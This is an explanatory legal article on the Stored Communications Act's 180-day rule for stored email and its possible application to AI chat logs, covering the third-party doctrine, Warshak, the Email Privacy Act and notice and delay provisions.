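# The 180-Day Rule of the Stored Communications Act and Government Access to AI Chat Logs

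## How the US government obtains data that companies hold about their users

The Stored Communications Act is a US federal law that defines when companies may or must give the government their customers' stored messages and account records. Congress passed it in 1986, and it remains the main federal law on the subject. Investigators now also ask AI companies for records of what people typed to their chatbots, so lawyers have to work out how the act applies to those records.

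Suppose a city police detective is investigating a fraud. About a year ago, the suspect sent an email that may describe the scheme, and in the same week asked a chatbot for help wording the false invoices. An email company still has the message, and an AI company still has the conversation in a chat log, the stored record of what a user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. What must the detective show, and to whom, before each company has to hand over its copy? The Stored Communications Act gives some messages weaker protection once they have been in storage for more than 180 days, so under the statute's text the email's age matters. It is much less clear whether the 180-day rule also applies to the chatbot conversation, whether the Constitution allows the rule in either case, and whether age is a sensible test at all.

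Investigators can sometimes get chat logs without going to the company. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) mentions a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect gave them a phone's passcode and agreed to a search. They found conversations with ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Other rules govern searches of a suspect's own device. The Stored Communications Act applies when investigators seek data from the company. It binds city police as well as federal agents, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* includes states and their political subdivisions among "governmental entities".

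### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

To compel a company to disclose data, an investigator needs legal process, and the Act recognizes three main kinds.

A subpoena, a written demand for records or testimony, is the easiest form of legal process to get. Some agencies have statutory power to issue their own, called administrative subpoenas, which need no advance approval from a judge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015). Prosecutors use other subpoenas for a trial or on behalf of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. The legal standard is also low. The law professor Orin Kerr explained in *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (2004) that a subpoena will generally satisfy the Constitution if it seeks relevant information and is not overbroad.

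A judge issues a 2703(d) order, named after subsection (d) of section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The government must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the data are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Before Congress raised the standard in 1994, the government needed only reason to believe the data were relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry. The standard is still lower than probable cause, and Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) equates it with reasonable suspicion, which police need to stop someone briefly on the street. The company can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order if it covers an unusually large volume of records or would otherwise impose an undue burden.

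A warrant also comes from a judge, who may issue it only on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a search will turn up particular evidence of a crime. Officers with a warrant for a house go in and take what it describes, but under the Act they normally send the warrant to the company, whose staff find the data and send it back. Congress made explicit in 2002 that no officer needs to be present. This kind of warrant therefore works much like a subpoena, except that it requires a judge's approval and must meet a much higher threshold.

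In the fraud case, a victim's statement that the invoices came from a certain email address would make that account's records relevant, which is enough for a subpoena. For a 2703(d) order, the detective would want firmer evidence, such as bank statements showing that money moved within hours of each message. A warrant might rest on a sworn statement from a former business partner who read an email in the account laying out the plan. Because all of this evidence concerns the email account, a judge would want separate grounds for believing that the AI company also holds evidence of the fraud. A detective's guess that the suspect used a chatbot would not be enough.

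Investigators may use stronger legal process than the statute requires. They can also ask a provider to preserve the records it already has while they prepare their paperwork. The provider must then keep those records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. The statute does not require a judge's approval for these requests.

### Content and non-content records

The legal process the detective needs depends partly on whether the data are content. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes the contents of a communication as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Data about the account or its use are non-content records. The earlier wiretap law also counted the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication as contents, but Congress removed both from the definition in 1986. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its report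 on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), that the change separates the meaning of a communication from the fact that it took place and from "transactional records about it".

For the detective's two companies the line falls roughly like this:

| | Content | Non-content records |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The text of the message; the invoice attached to it | The sender's and recipient's addresses; the time of sending; the IP address from which the user logged in |
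| Chatbot | The prompt asking for help with the invoices; an uploaded draft; the model's reply | The name on the account; session times; the IP address; the credit card that pays for the subscription |

The Act lets the government obtain certain basic customer records with only a subpoena. These are the customer's name and address, telephone connection records or session times and durations, the length and types of service, the telephone number or network address, and the means of payment, including any card or bank account number. Such records identify the customer and show when they were online, which may be all that an investigator who has only a screen name still needs.

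A single demand can involve both kinds of data. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case obtained a warrant addressed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They did not know the suspect's name, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified the account by that prompt and the chatbot's response, which are content, and required OpenAI to disclose the user's names, session histories, IP addresses and other identifying details.

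### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

The Act adds to the Constitution's protections, and Congress wrote it largely because it worried about what the Constitution left unsettled. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A search ordinarily requires a warrant, so it matters what counts as a search. For most of the cases discussed here, the answer comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that they had carried out a search, even though they never entered the booth, because they had violated the privacy on which the caller justifiably relied.

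In a separate opinion in *Katz*, Justice Harlan turned the idea into a two-part test. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. If either part is not met, the government has not conducted a search under this test and needs no warrant.

In the 1970s the Court applied the test to information held by companies. The first of the two leading cases began in January 1973, when firefighters and sheriff's officials at a warehouse fire in Georgia found a distillery and untaxed whiskey. Mitch Miller was renting the building. Two weeks later Treasury agents presented grand jury subpoenas to two banks where Miller had accounts. A court clerk had issued the forms blank, and the federal prosecutor's office had filled them in. The banks handed over copies of checks and other account records without telling Miller,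 and prosecutors used the checks at trial.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the papers his banks held about him. The Court reasoned that these were the banks' own business records. Even the original checks and deposit slips contained only information that Miller had chosen to give the banks and that their staff saw in their normal work. Justice Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other person will pass the information to the government. The Court said this applied even if the customer shared the information for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential.

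The other case concerned telephone numbers. In 1976 a Baltimore woman, Patricia McDonough, began to receive threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith and asked the telephone company to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line. They had no warrant or court order. The device recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) decided by five votes to three that this was not a search. Callers know that they must convey the number to the company to complete a call, the majority reasoned, and people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily turn over to third parties. That is the third-party doctrine. (The Court has since revisited its reach for location data, in *Carpenter v. United States*, in 2018 and *Chatrie v. United States*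 in 2026.)

Smith also argued that a local caller could reasonably expect the number dialed to go unrecorded, because the telephone company did not usually record local calls. This argument is relevant to any company that chooses which records to keep. The majority rejected it because the caller had given the company information it was free to record, whether or not it did so. Otherwise, the Court said, constitutional protection would depend on the "billing practices of a private corporation".

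Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected to the idea of assumed risk. He argued that people who cannot get by without a telephone have no real choice about giving numbers to the company, and that telling a business something for one purpose does not mean agreeing that the police may have it. Justice Stewart, also dissenting, objected to treating numbers differently from conversations. He argued that a list of the numbers someone has called can reveal intimate details of that person's life, and that *Katz* protected conversations even though the company's equipment carries them too.

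### Why stored email was exposed in 1986

Stewart's point shows why email was hard to classify. If the rule is that content deserves protection and routing information does not, an email is like a phone call and *Katz* covers it. The majority in *Smith* gave this reading some support by stressing that pen registers do not acquire the contents of calls. If the rule is that people lose protection for whatever they hand to a company, an email looks more like one of Miller's deposit slips. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Miller* that checks "are not confidential communications", which leaves room to argue that letters and emails are different. In 2004, Kerr still thought it was an open question whether email was protected.

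The way email worked created a real risk that the Constitution would not protect it. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, the sender typed a message into a terminal, and the message travelled over telephone lines to an electronic mail company's computer. If the addressee subscribed to the service, the computer held the message until the addressee called in to collect it. If not, the company could print and mail it. Either way, a third party had a readable copy and often kept one after delivery. The committee cited *Miller* and warned that information under the control of such a company "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection".

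The wiretap statute that Congress passed in 1968 did not protect email either. It was written for voice communications and applied only where a human ear could hear the contents. The Constitution and postal laws protected paper letters, and the wiretap law protected telephone calls, but email had no comparable federal protection. In October 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, called the protections for email "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent".

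Winning the argument about *Katz* might not have been enough. Kerr pointed out that the government can generally subpoena even property in which someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy, so long as the demand is relevant and reasonably narrow. In Kerr's example, a Kansas City lawyer named Harry Schwimmer closed an office and stored the files in a company's warehouse. A grand jury served the company with two subpoenas, and in 1956 a federal appeals court rejected one as too broad but upheld the narrower one without requiring probable cause. Courts could treat an email company's computer like the warehouse. And because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, a private email company could read its customers' messages and voluntarily give them to the police.

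### The 1986 law and the companies it covers

Congress responded with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which has three main parts. Title I extended the wiretap law to electronic communications, and would apply if the detective wanted to read the suspect's emails as they arrived. Title II, the Stored Communications Act, governs the year-old email because the company already has it in storage. Title III regulates pen registers, the devices the Court had left outside the Fourth Amendment in *Smith*.

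The Act restricts what providers may disclose voluntarily and sets the process the government must use to compel disclosure. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the Act was modeled on the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which governs access to customers' financial records. Congress was again writing privacy rules for information that the Constitution, as the Court had read it in *Miller*, might not protect.

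These rules do not apply to every business that holds data. They apply to two kinds of service, which match two things that people did with other people's computers in 1986:

- An electronic communication service (ECS) gives its users the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications, as a telephone company or an electronic mail company did in 1986.
- A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing by means of an electronic communications system, as a data-processing firm did when a hospital sent it records to store or analyze.

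The RCS category looks odd now because it dates from a time before spreadsheet programs, when, Kerr explains, customers paid outside firms to do what would today be simple number-crunching. The categories can overlap, and the Senate Judiciary Committee expected that some remote computing services would offer communication services too. Any analysis under the Act has to begin by classifying the provider, because the Act does not protect customers of a company that is neither an ECS nor an RCS, and they have only the Fourth Amendment. The detective's email company is easy to classify, because the committee named electronic mail companies as an example of an ECS. There is no such example for the AI company. Brookings lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon among the providers that the 1986 law governs, but none of the statute's categories was written with chatbots in mind.

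## How the 180-day rule works and why Congress chose it

After classifying the email company as an ECS, the detective still does not know which legal process to use. In an archived manual, the Department of Justice told prosecutors to next classify the information they wanted, and then decide whether they were compelling disclosure or accepting what the company offered. Most of the difficulty comes from classifying the information. Kerr explains that the categories depend on what the company is doing with a particular copy of a message. A company can hold one copy as an ECS, another as an RCS and another as neither, so the rules that apply to an email can change while it stays on the same server.

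### What section 2703 requires

Subsection (a) of section 2703 of the U.S. Code covers content that an ECS holds in "electronic storage", a term the statute defines more narrowly than its ordinary meaning. If the content has been stored for 180 days or less, the government may compel disclosure "only pursuant to a warrant", and the subsection does not require it to notify the customer. After more than 180 days, the government may instead use "the means available under subsection (b)".

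Subsection (b) contains the rules that Congress wrote for remote computing services. It gives the government a choice:

- a warrant, with no required notice to the customer;
- an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena, with notice to the customer beforehand;
- a 2703(d) order, also with notice beforehand.

Content held by an RCS falls under subsection (b) regardless of its age. The government can use a subpoena with notice to get a file that a hospital uploaded this morning, just as it can for one uploaded five years ago. The 180-day rule applies these same rules for outsourced data to an email that has been in electronic storage for more than 180 days, rather than setting a separate, weaker standard.

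Subsection (b) covers only some of the content on an RCS's computers. The company must hold the content on a customer's behalf, and must have received it electronically from the customer or produced it by processing what the customer sent. It must also hold the content solely to provide storage or processing, and the subsection does not apply if the company is authorized to access the content to provide any other service. These conditions suited a data-processing firm in 1986. They are harder to apply to a company that uses its customers' content for other purposes, which is one reason chat logs are difficult to place in a tier.

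Although a subpoena and a 2703(d) order both require notice, an investigator may go to a judge for the order partly because it covers more records. A subpoena with notice gets the old email and the basic customer records. A 2703(d) order with notice also gets all the other non-content records, such as the addresses of the people with whom the customer corresponded.

The Act also does little to limit how much the government receives. Kerr (2013), in *The Next Generation Privacy Act*, compares the Act's disclosure rules to an on/off switch because if the government can get one record in a category, the Act lets it get all of them. If someone has used an email account for ten years, the 180-day rule leaves about nine and a half years of messages with weaker protection. The Constitution still bars overbroad subpoenas, but the Act does not require the government to specify which of those messages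 it needs.

Fourteen laws amended section 2703 between 1988 and 2018, but none changed the 180-day threshold. One of them, in 2001, extended the section's rules on content to stored wire communications, such as voicemail.

### Notice to the customer, and how the government can delay it

When the government uses a subpoena or a 2703(d) order for content, notice gives the customer a chance to object before the provider hands anything over. Section 2704 sets out a procedure the government may use for this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's 1986 report, the government can require the provider to copy the messages within two business days, without telling the customer, so that nobody can destroy the evidence. Once the provider confirms that the copy exists, the government has three days to notify the customer, who then has 14 days to ask a court to block the demand.

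The grounds for that challenge are narrow. The customer can argue that the records are not relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, or that the government has not substantially complied with the Act. Lack of probable cause is not a ground under this procedure. A customer who loses cannot appeal immediately.

The government can also postpone the notice under section 2705, for up to 90 days at a time. It needs reason to believe that telling the customer may have an "adverse result". The Act counts the following as adverse results:

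- danger to someone's life or physical safety;
- flight from prosecution;
- destruction of evidence or tampering with it;
- intimidation of potential witnesses;
- other serious harm to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial.

With a 2703(d) order, a judge decides whether to allow the delay. With an administrative or grand jury subpoena, a supervisory official, such as the agent in charge of a regional office or a chief prosecutor, can authorize it by signing a written certification. When the delay and any extensions run out, the government must send the customer a copy of the legal process, with an explanation of what it sought or obtained and who approved the delay.

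Under the text of the Act, the detective could get a year-old email without a judge's approval. A prosecutor would issue a grand jury subpoena, and a supervisor would certify that the customer might destroy evidence if warned. The email company would hand over the message, and the customer might not hear about it until three months later.

That certification postpones only the government's own notice, so the company could still warn its customer. To prevent this, the government must ask a court for an order forbidding the company to tell anyone. This requirement applies even if the demand was a subpoena. According to the committee, the court must grant the order if disclosure would lead to one of the adverse results. The government can also seek such an order alongside a warrant, when it has no duty to notify the customer itself.

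The Act requires notice to the "subscriber or customer" of the service, who may not be the person under investigation. If a detective asks for the copy of a suspect's email in the recipient's mailbox, the notice goes to the recipient, and the suspect has no right to notice under these provisions.

### One email, from arrival to day 181

The warrant rule in subsection (a) applies only to email in electronic storage, which the statute defines as either "temporary, intermediate storage" incidental to a message's transmission or storage by an electronic communication service (ECS) for backup protection. An email that someone has read and left in an inbox does not clearly fit either part of this definition.

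Suppose the suspect's email went to an accomplice with an account at a commercial email company. It arrived on March 1, and the accomplice has not yet collected it. Everyone agrees that an email at this stage is in electronic storage, so the government needs a warrant.

On March 10 the accomplice opens the email and leaves it on the server. On what Kerr called the traditional understanding, the company has now finished delivering the message and is simply storing it for a customer, as an RCS does, so subsection (b) applies at once. Some courts have held instead that the opened copy can remain in electronic storage as a backup. On that view, the government still needs a warrant on March 10, and the weaker rules take effect on August 29, 181 days after the email arrived.

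| Stage | If opening the email ends electronic storage | If the opened email remains in electronic storage as a backup |
|---|---|---|
| March 1: arrives, unopened | Warrant | Warrant |
| March 10: opened and left on the server | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | Warrant |
| August 29: still there, opened in March | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant |
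| August 29: still there, never opened | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant | Subpoena with notice, 2703(d) order with notice, or warrant |

On the traditional understanding, an email loses the protection of the warrant rule when the recipient opens it, so day 181 makes no difference to it. The 180-day rule then matters only for mail that has sat unread for six months and for the provider's backups of such mail. If opened mail remains in electronic storage, the rule matters much more, because it also governs the messages that people read and keep.

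No one still needs to retrieve the copy in the suspect's sent-mail folder, so by the logic of the traditional understanding, it would be in remote storage from the start. The Act would then never require the government to get a warrant for it.

The answer also changes if the accomplice's account belongs to an employer or a university. The Act defines an RCS as a service to the public, and these accounts are usually open only to staff or students. The organization is still an ECS while the email is unopened, so the warrant rule applies. On the traditional understanding, once the accomplice opens the email, the organization is neither an ECS nor an RCS for that copy, so the Act no longer protects it and only the Fourth Amendment remains.

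### Whether opened email is still in electronic storage

The leading case for the broader reading, *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), arose from a business lawsuit rather than a police investigation. One side's lawyer served a sweeping subpoena on the other side's email provider. The provider put hundreds of messages, many of them private and irrelevant to the dispute, on a website for the lawyer to read. People whose messages were exposed sued under a separate part of the Act, which bans unauthorized access to communications in electronic storage. Because section 2703 uses the same term, the court's interpretation also affected what investigators needed to obtain stored messages.

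The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the opened messages were in electronic storage. It reasoned that the provider's copy is a backup, whether or not the user has already read the message, because the user can download it again if needed. The protection lasts until the message "has expired in the normal course".

The Justice Department argued, as a friend of the court, that the backup part of the definition covers only copies of messages still awaiting delivery. The judges replied that this reading would make the backup part almost redundant, because the other part already covers temporary storage during transmission.

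Kerr called the court's analysis "quite implausible." Providers regularly copy their whole servers in case of a crash, and may keep the copies for a long time. Without the backup part, he argued, the government could avoid the warrant rule by asking for the provider's backup of an unopened email instead of the email itself. Section 2704 also uses "backup copy" to mean a copy that the provider makes for administrative purposes.

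Kerr also objects that section 2703(a) already limits the warrant rule to 180 days for messages in electronic storage, so it would be strange for the definition of that term to contain a second, vaguer limit. He adds that investigators have to know which legal process to use before they see the messages, when they normally cannot tell whether a user still needs a particular email. This practical objection seems the hardest to answer, because a detective can find out when a message arrived, and perhaps whether anyone has opened it, but not whether it has expired in the normal course.

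Webmail complicated the argument, because most of its users leave their messages on the provider's server and never download a separate copy. In *United States v. Weaver* (2009), federal prosecutors in Illinois used a trial subpoena to seek the contents of a Hotmail account. Microsoft, which ran Hotmail from within the Ninth Circuit, relied on *Theofel* and withheld opened emails that were less than 181 days old. The trial court ordered Microsoft to produce them, reasoning that a message on the server is not a backup if it is the only copy. *Theofel* had acknowledged that messages are not stored for backup when a remote computing service is the only place the user keeps them.

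Ten years later another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Hately v. Watts* (2019), a man had used someone else's password to search Patrick Hately's college email account, and said he had looked only at messages that had already been opened. The trial court ruled that those messages were not in electronic storage. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that opened messages in a web-based account can be in storage for backup protection. The court thought it made no sense to protect unread junk mail more than messages a person chooses to open and keep.

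In the table, *Weaver* supports the middle column for webmail, while *Theofel* and *Hately* support the right-hand one. The disagreement affects only opened emails up to 180 days old, but these make up most of the recent mail in an ordinary account. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2015 that the definition of electronic storage had "confused the lower courts", and that several reform bills would have stopped relying on it. The dispute now matters less to police because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email of any age.

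### Why Congress drew the line at 180 days

The 180-day rule has three common explanations. Congress gave the one about business records in 1986, while the other two are mostly later inferences about its reasoning.

- Business records: after six months, a message on a provider's computer is more like a business record held by a third party than like a letter in the mail.
- Abandonment: a person who leaves a message on a provider's computer for six months has given it up.
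- Costly storage: storing data was expensive, so providers would rarely keep messages for more than six months.

According to Kerr's summary of the Office of Technology Assessment's October 1985 report, the wiretap law did not cover stored email because reading a stored message is not an interception, and any Fourth Amendment protection might not extend to the backup copies that email companies kept. These gaps explain why Congress wanted a statute for stored messages, but not why it chose to protect them less after six months.

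The main source for why Congress chose the 180-day rule is the House Judiciary Committee's report on its version of the bill. *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a Department of Justice index of the law's history, dates the report to June 19, 1986. The committee required a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less because it had concluded that the Fourth Amendment protected the contents of stored messages. It thought that a message kept for longer than 180 days had come to resemble ordinary business records and therefore called for a different standard.

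The rules for older messages fit that explanation well. The Right to Financial Privacy Act, the model for the 1986 law, had already given bank customers notice and a chance to object. But the comparison with bank records is weaker at explaining why a message's age should matter. In *Miller*, the customer lost Fourth Amendment protection as soon as he gave information to the bank, regardless of how long the bank kept the checks. If an email is like a bank record, it is hard to see why it should become one only after six months, and the comparison does not explain why the period is six months rather than three or twelve.

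The Senate Judiciary Committee's report sets out the 180-day line in its explanation of section 2703 but gives no reason for it. Elsewhere in the report, the committee observed that email and data-processing companies often kept copies of customers' information "for approximately 3 months to ensure system integrity". If that was typical, most messages would have been deleted well before day 181, and the warrant rule would have protected unopened mail for as long as it existed. The committee also wrote that the customer's privacy interest in the information "should not change" just because a third party held it. That reasoning supports protecting stored messages, but it fits poorly with a rule that weakens the protection while the same third party still holds the message.

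Judging by their dates, the House report is better evidence than the Senate report of what members could have read before they voted. The House committee reported four days before the House first passed the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report is dated October 17, but according to the history published with it, the Senate passed the bill on October 1 and the House voted again on October 2.

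Abandonment is probably the best-known explanation today, and members of Congress who wanted to repeal the rule have repeated it. It draws on the legal principle that police generally do not need a warrant to search abandoned property. It also makes some sense on the traditional understanding of electronic storage, under which the rule would have applied mainly to messages that nobody had collected for six months.

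The rest of the Act is harder to reconcile with the idea that old messages are abandoned property. Unless the government has a warrant or grounds for delay, it must notify the customer before getting the old message, and the customer can object. It would be strange to give those rights to someone who had abandoned the message. The Act also applies the same weaker rules to files that customers pay a remote computing service (RCS) to store, from the day they upload them. A hospital that sends its records to a data bank for safekeeping has not abandoned them.

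The storage-cost explanation has more support. The Harvard Law & Policy Review attributes the 180-day line to a belief that providers routinely erased customer information after six months because it was expensive to keep. Calabrese (2015), testifying to the House Judiciary Committee in favor of reform, likewise recalled that providers in 1986 offered little storage and charged a lot for it. Both accounts came decades later, but they are broadly consistent with the Senate committee's remark about three months. Unlike the other explanations, expensive storage would explain why Congress did not expect the rule to affect many messages, but it does not show that the messages that survived deserved less protection.

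According to Kerr, the high cost of storage shaped the whole 1986 law. Stored data was relatively rare, so Congress treated live wiretapping as the main threat to privacy and access to stored messages as a lesser one. To listen in on a telephone call, investigators had to show a special need, be investigating one of a list of serious crimes, and get approval from both senior Justice Department officials and a judge. They also had to limit what they recorded and whom they told about it. The Stored Communications Act placed no such limits on what investigators could do with an old email after obtaining it.

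## How warrants became the practice for email while the rule stayed law

The 180-day rule lost most of its practical force because of a fraud case against Steven Warshak. His Cincinnati company sold Enzyte, a supplement that supposedly enlarged erections, and signed customers up for repeat shipments without telling them. After a jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering, he appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. He argued that investigators had needed a warrant to get his email from his internet provider, NuVox.

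### The ruling in Warshak

In October 2004, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators asked NuVox to start keeping copies of all email to and from Warshak's account. NuVox normally deleted messages once he had downloaded them. In January 2005 the government used a subpoena to collect what NuVox had saved, and in May it used a 2703(d) order to collect the rest. It received about 27,000 emails. The government had permission to delay notice for 90 days and never asked for an extension, but Warshak did not learn of either demand until May 2006.

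The copies NuVox handed over in January were at most four months old, so the 180-day rule cannot explain why the government thought a subpoena was enough. The government had told the magistrate judge that an email is no longer in electronic storage once the user has "accessed, viewed, or downloaded" it, which is the traditional understanding of opened mail. The court's ruling made no distinction by age, so it also covered mail older than 180 days.

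The judges applied the two-part test from *Katz*. They readily found that Warshak expected privacy, given how sensitive and "sometimes damning" his messages were. To decide whether that expectation was reasonable, they compared email with letters and phone calls. A sealed letter passes through the hands of perhaps dozens of mail carriers, any of whom could open it, yet police need a warrant to read it. Telephone companies could listen to calls when the Supreme Court decided *Katz*, yet the Court still ruled for the caller in the phone booth. The judges reasoned that an email provider does the same job as the post office or the telephone company, so it would "defy common sense" to protect email less.

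The government had argued in an earlier round of the litigation that NuVox's subscriber agreement let the company look at customers' information for certain purposes. The court answered that telephone companies had a similar right in the 1960s, and that hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids enter their rooms to change the towels. But it left open whether a broader agreement could defeat the expectation of privacy, and said that one might if the provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' email.

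*Miller* was the harder obstacle, because Warshak had left his messages with a company just as Miller had left checks with a bank. The court gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, Miller's case involved simple business records, while email can contain confidential communications of any kind. Second, Miller gave the bank information to use in its business, while NuVox was only an intermediary for emails addressed to other people. The second reason seems stronger, since checks can also be revealing, but that reason applies only to companies that carry messages between others.

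The court held that the government may not compel a commercial provider to turn over the contents of a subscriber's emails without a warrant based on probable cause. It said the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it purports to allow the government to do so without a warrant. The opinion does not discuss the rule behind Kerr's warehouse example, that the government can obtain private papers with a reasonable subpoena. Civil agencies later relied on a version of that rule.

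### Why the jury could still see the emails

Courts normally exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search, to deter such searches. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court made an exception for officers who reasonably rely on a statute that a court later finds unconstitutional, because punishing officers for the legislature's mistake would not deter such searches. The exception does not apply if a reasonable officer should have known that the statute was invalid. The Sixth Circuit added that officers cannot claim the exception if they go beyond what the statute they say they relied on allows.

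The court found the investigators' reliance on the Act reasonable because the Act had been in force since 1986 and the court knew of no successful Fourth Amendment challenge to it. Warshak replied that the investigators had not followed the Act. The government conceded that it had given notice late, but the court found this irrelevant because the investigators already had the emails when they broke the notice rules.

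His complaint about the preservation request was more serious. The Justice Department had told agents in its manual not to use such requests for messages that did not yet exist. The court accepted that the government might never have got the emails without the request. But it said that investigators had obtained them through the subpoena and the court order, and that only compliance with the provisions governing those mattered. Judge Keith agreed with the result but called the practice "back-door wiretapping".

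Warshak's convictions therefore stood, although the court sent the case back for resentencing on other grounds. The emails probably made little difference, since prosecutors introduced only three of them at trial.

The judges could have decided the case on good faith alone and left the constitutional question open. They explained that if every court did so, a statute could shield unconstitutional searches indefinitely. They also warned that a reasonable officer could no longer assume that the Constitution permits warrantless searches of private email. After that, officers in the Sixth Circuit largely could not rely on good faith to defend such searches.

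### How one circuit's ruling became national practice

The decision bound federal courts in only four states. According to a 2024 essay by the lawyer Richard McCutcheon, the government did not take the issue further because it could still use the evidence. The Supreme Court therefore never had the chance to extend the decision's rule nationwide or reject it.

The large providers applied *Warshak* everywhere, even where it was not binding. By January 2013, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook all required warrants for content and based their policies on the ruling, according to The Hill's *Facebook, email providers say they require warrants for private data seizures*. Microsoft made an exception for risks of death or serious injury. In *Who Has Your Back 2013* (2013), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, began grading companies on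 whether they required a warrant for content. In *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2015), Salgado, a Google executive and former Justice Department lawyer, told the Senate that *Warshak* was "effectively the law of the land".

Providers could make warrants the practice for email because the government needs their cooperation or a court's help. When a company refuses a subpoena, investigators have to ask a judge to enforce it, and they risk a second appeals court agreeing with the Sixth Circuit. In an ordinary criminal case with good evidence, getting a warrant is probably less trouble.

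Agencies that could not get warrants had a harder time. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complained that the ruling had "greatly impeded" the agency's subpoenas to providers. The SEC's enforcement director, Ceresney, said in *Questions for the Record from Senator Grassley* that some companies resisted even when the account holder had agreed to the disclosure.

The Justice Department changed its practice before its public position. In May 2011, Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to members of Congress that the government thought the case was wrongly decided. But the House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on the repeal bill of that name, states that the Department began using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the decision and made this its policy in 2013.

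Documents from 2013 suggest the change was uneven. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked six US Attorneys' offices about their practice. In April a government lawyer, Christopher Harwood, reported that since *Warshak* none of them had authorized a request to a court for private content without a warrant or on less than probable cause. His answer covers 2703(d) orders, but perhaps not grand jury subpoenas, which need no request to a court. The website Privacy SOS pointed out that under the FBI's investigation guidelines, agents still did not always need a warrant.

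### What the Justice Department told Congress

By then the Department of Justice had stopped defending the 180-day rule. In March 2013 Elana Tyrangiel, speaking for the Department, told a House subcommittee that there was "no principled basis" for treating email differently once it was more than 180 days old (*Statement of Elana Tyrangiel*, 2013). She added that opened email should not get less protection than unopened email, which abandoned, at least as policy, the position the Department had taken in *Theofel* and *Weaver*. The Department repeated both points almost word for word in a written statement in December 2015 (Department of Justice, 2015).

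Both statements said that requiring a warrant for all stored content had "considerable merit", provided that Congress dealt with some limited problems. One was corporate email. Investigators have long used subpoenas to get a company's letters and memos, and the Department did not want the same documents to become harder to get because they were electronic. The other was civil enforcement, which became the main argument against the repeal bills.

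### The repeal that passed the House 419 to 0

In May 2011, Senator Patrick Leahy, who had introduced the 1986 law, proposed requiring a warrant for all content. The following year he attached the requirement to a video privacy bill, but it was dropped before that bill became law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a new version in 2013, but the full Senate never took it up. A similar House bill, the Email Privacy Act, gathered 272 cosponsors, more than half the members, but also got no floor vote, according to the Congressional Research Service.

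In the next Congress, the House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 0 on April 13, 2016, and the House passed it by 419 to 0 later that month. It would have required a warrant for content of any age held by an ECS or an RCS. It covered messages "stored, held, or maintained" by the provider as well as those in electronic storage, which would have ended the argument over whether the government needed a warrant for opened email.

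Earlier drafts would have required police to tell the customer within ten days of obtaining the messages. The version the committee approved also dropped that requirement, and instead let the provider warn its customer unless a court ordered it not to.

The bill stalled in the Senate over proposed amendments that the coalition behind it would not accept, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *ECPA is Older than Top Gun* (2017). Law enforcement groups had been asking for changes for some time. In 2015, Salgado argued against proposals to force providers to disclose data whenever an agency declared an emergency and to set fixed deadlines for answering warrants. The association of federal prosecutors, NAAUSA, accepted a warrant as the general rule for stored email in criminal cases but said the bill set higher barriers than those for searching a home.

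Nine members reintroduced the bill in the House on January 9, 2017. No version had passed both chambers by 2024, when McCutcheon reviewed the attempts, and members of Congress were still proposing an Email Privacy Act in 2026. Salgado called the bill "a modest effort to codify the status quo". The success of *Warshak* may have made the bill easier to postpone, because most of the people it would have protected already had that protection in practice.

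### Agencies that can issue subpoenas but cannot get warrants

The SEC can bring only civil cases, so it cannot get a criminal warrant. The Justice Department can seek one only for its own investigations. The repeal bill would therefore have left the SEC with no way to compel a provider to disclose email content. The Department raised the same concern about its own civil lawyers. Its examples were a landlord who sends racially harassing texts and then denies owning the account, and a bankrupt company whose only remaining emails are on a cloud provider's servers.

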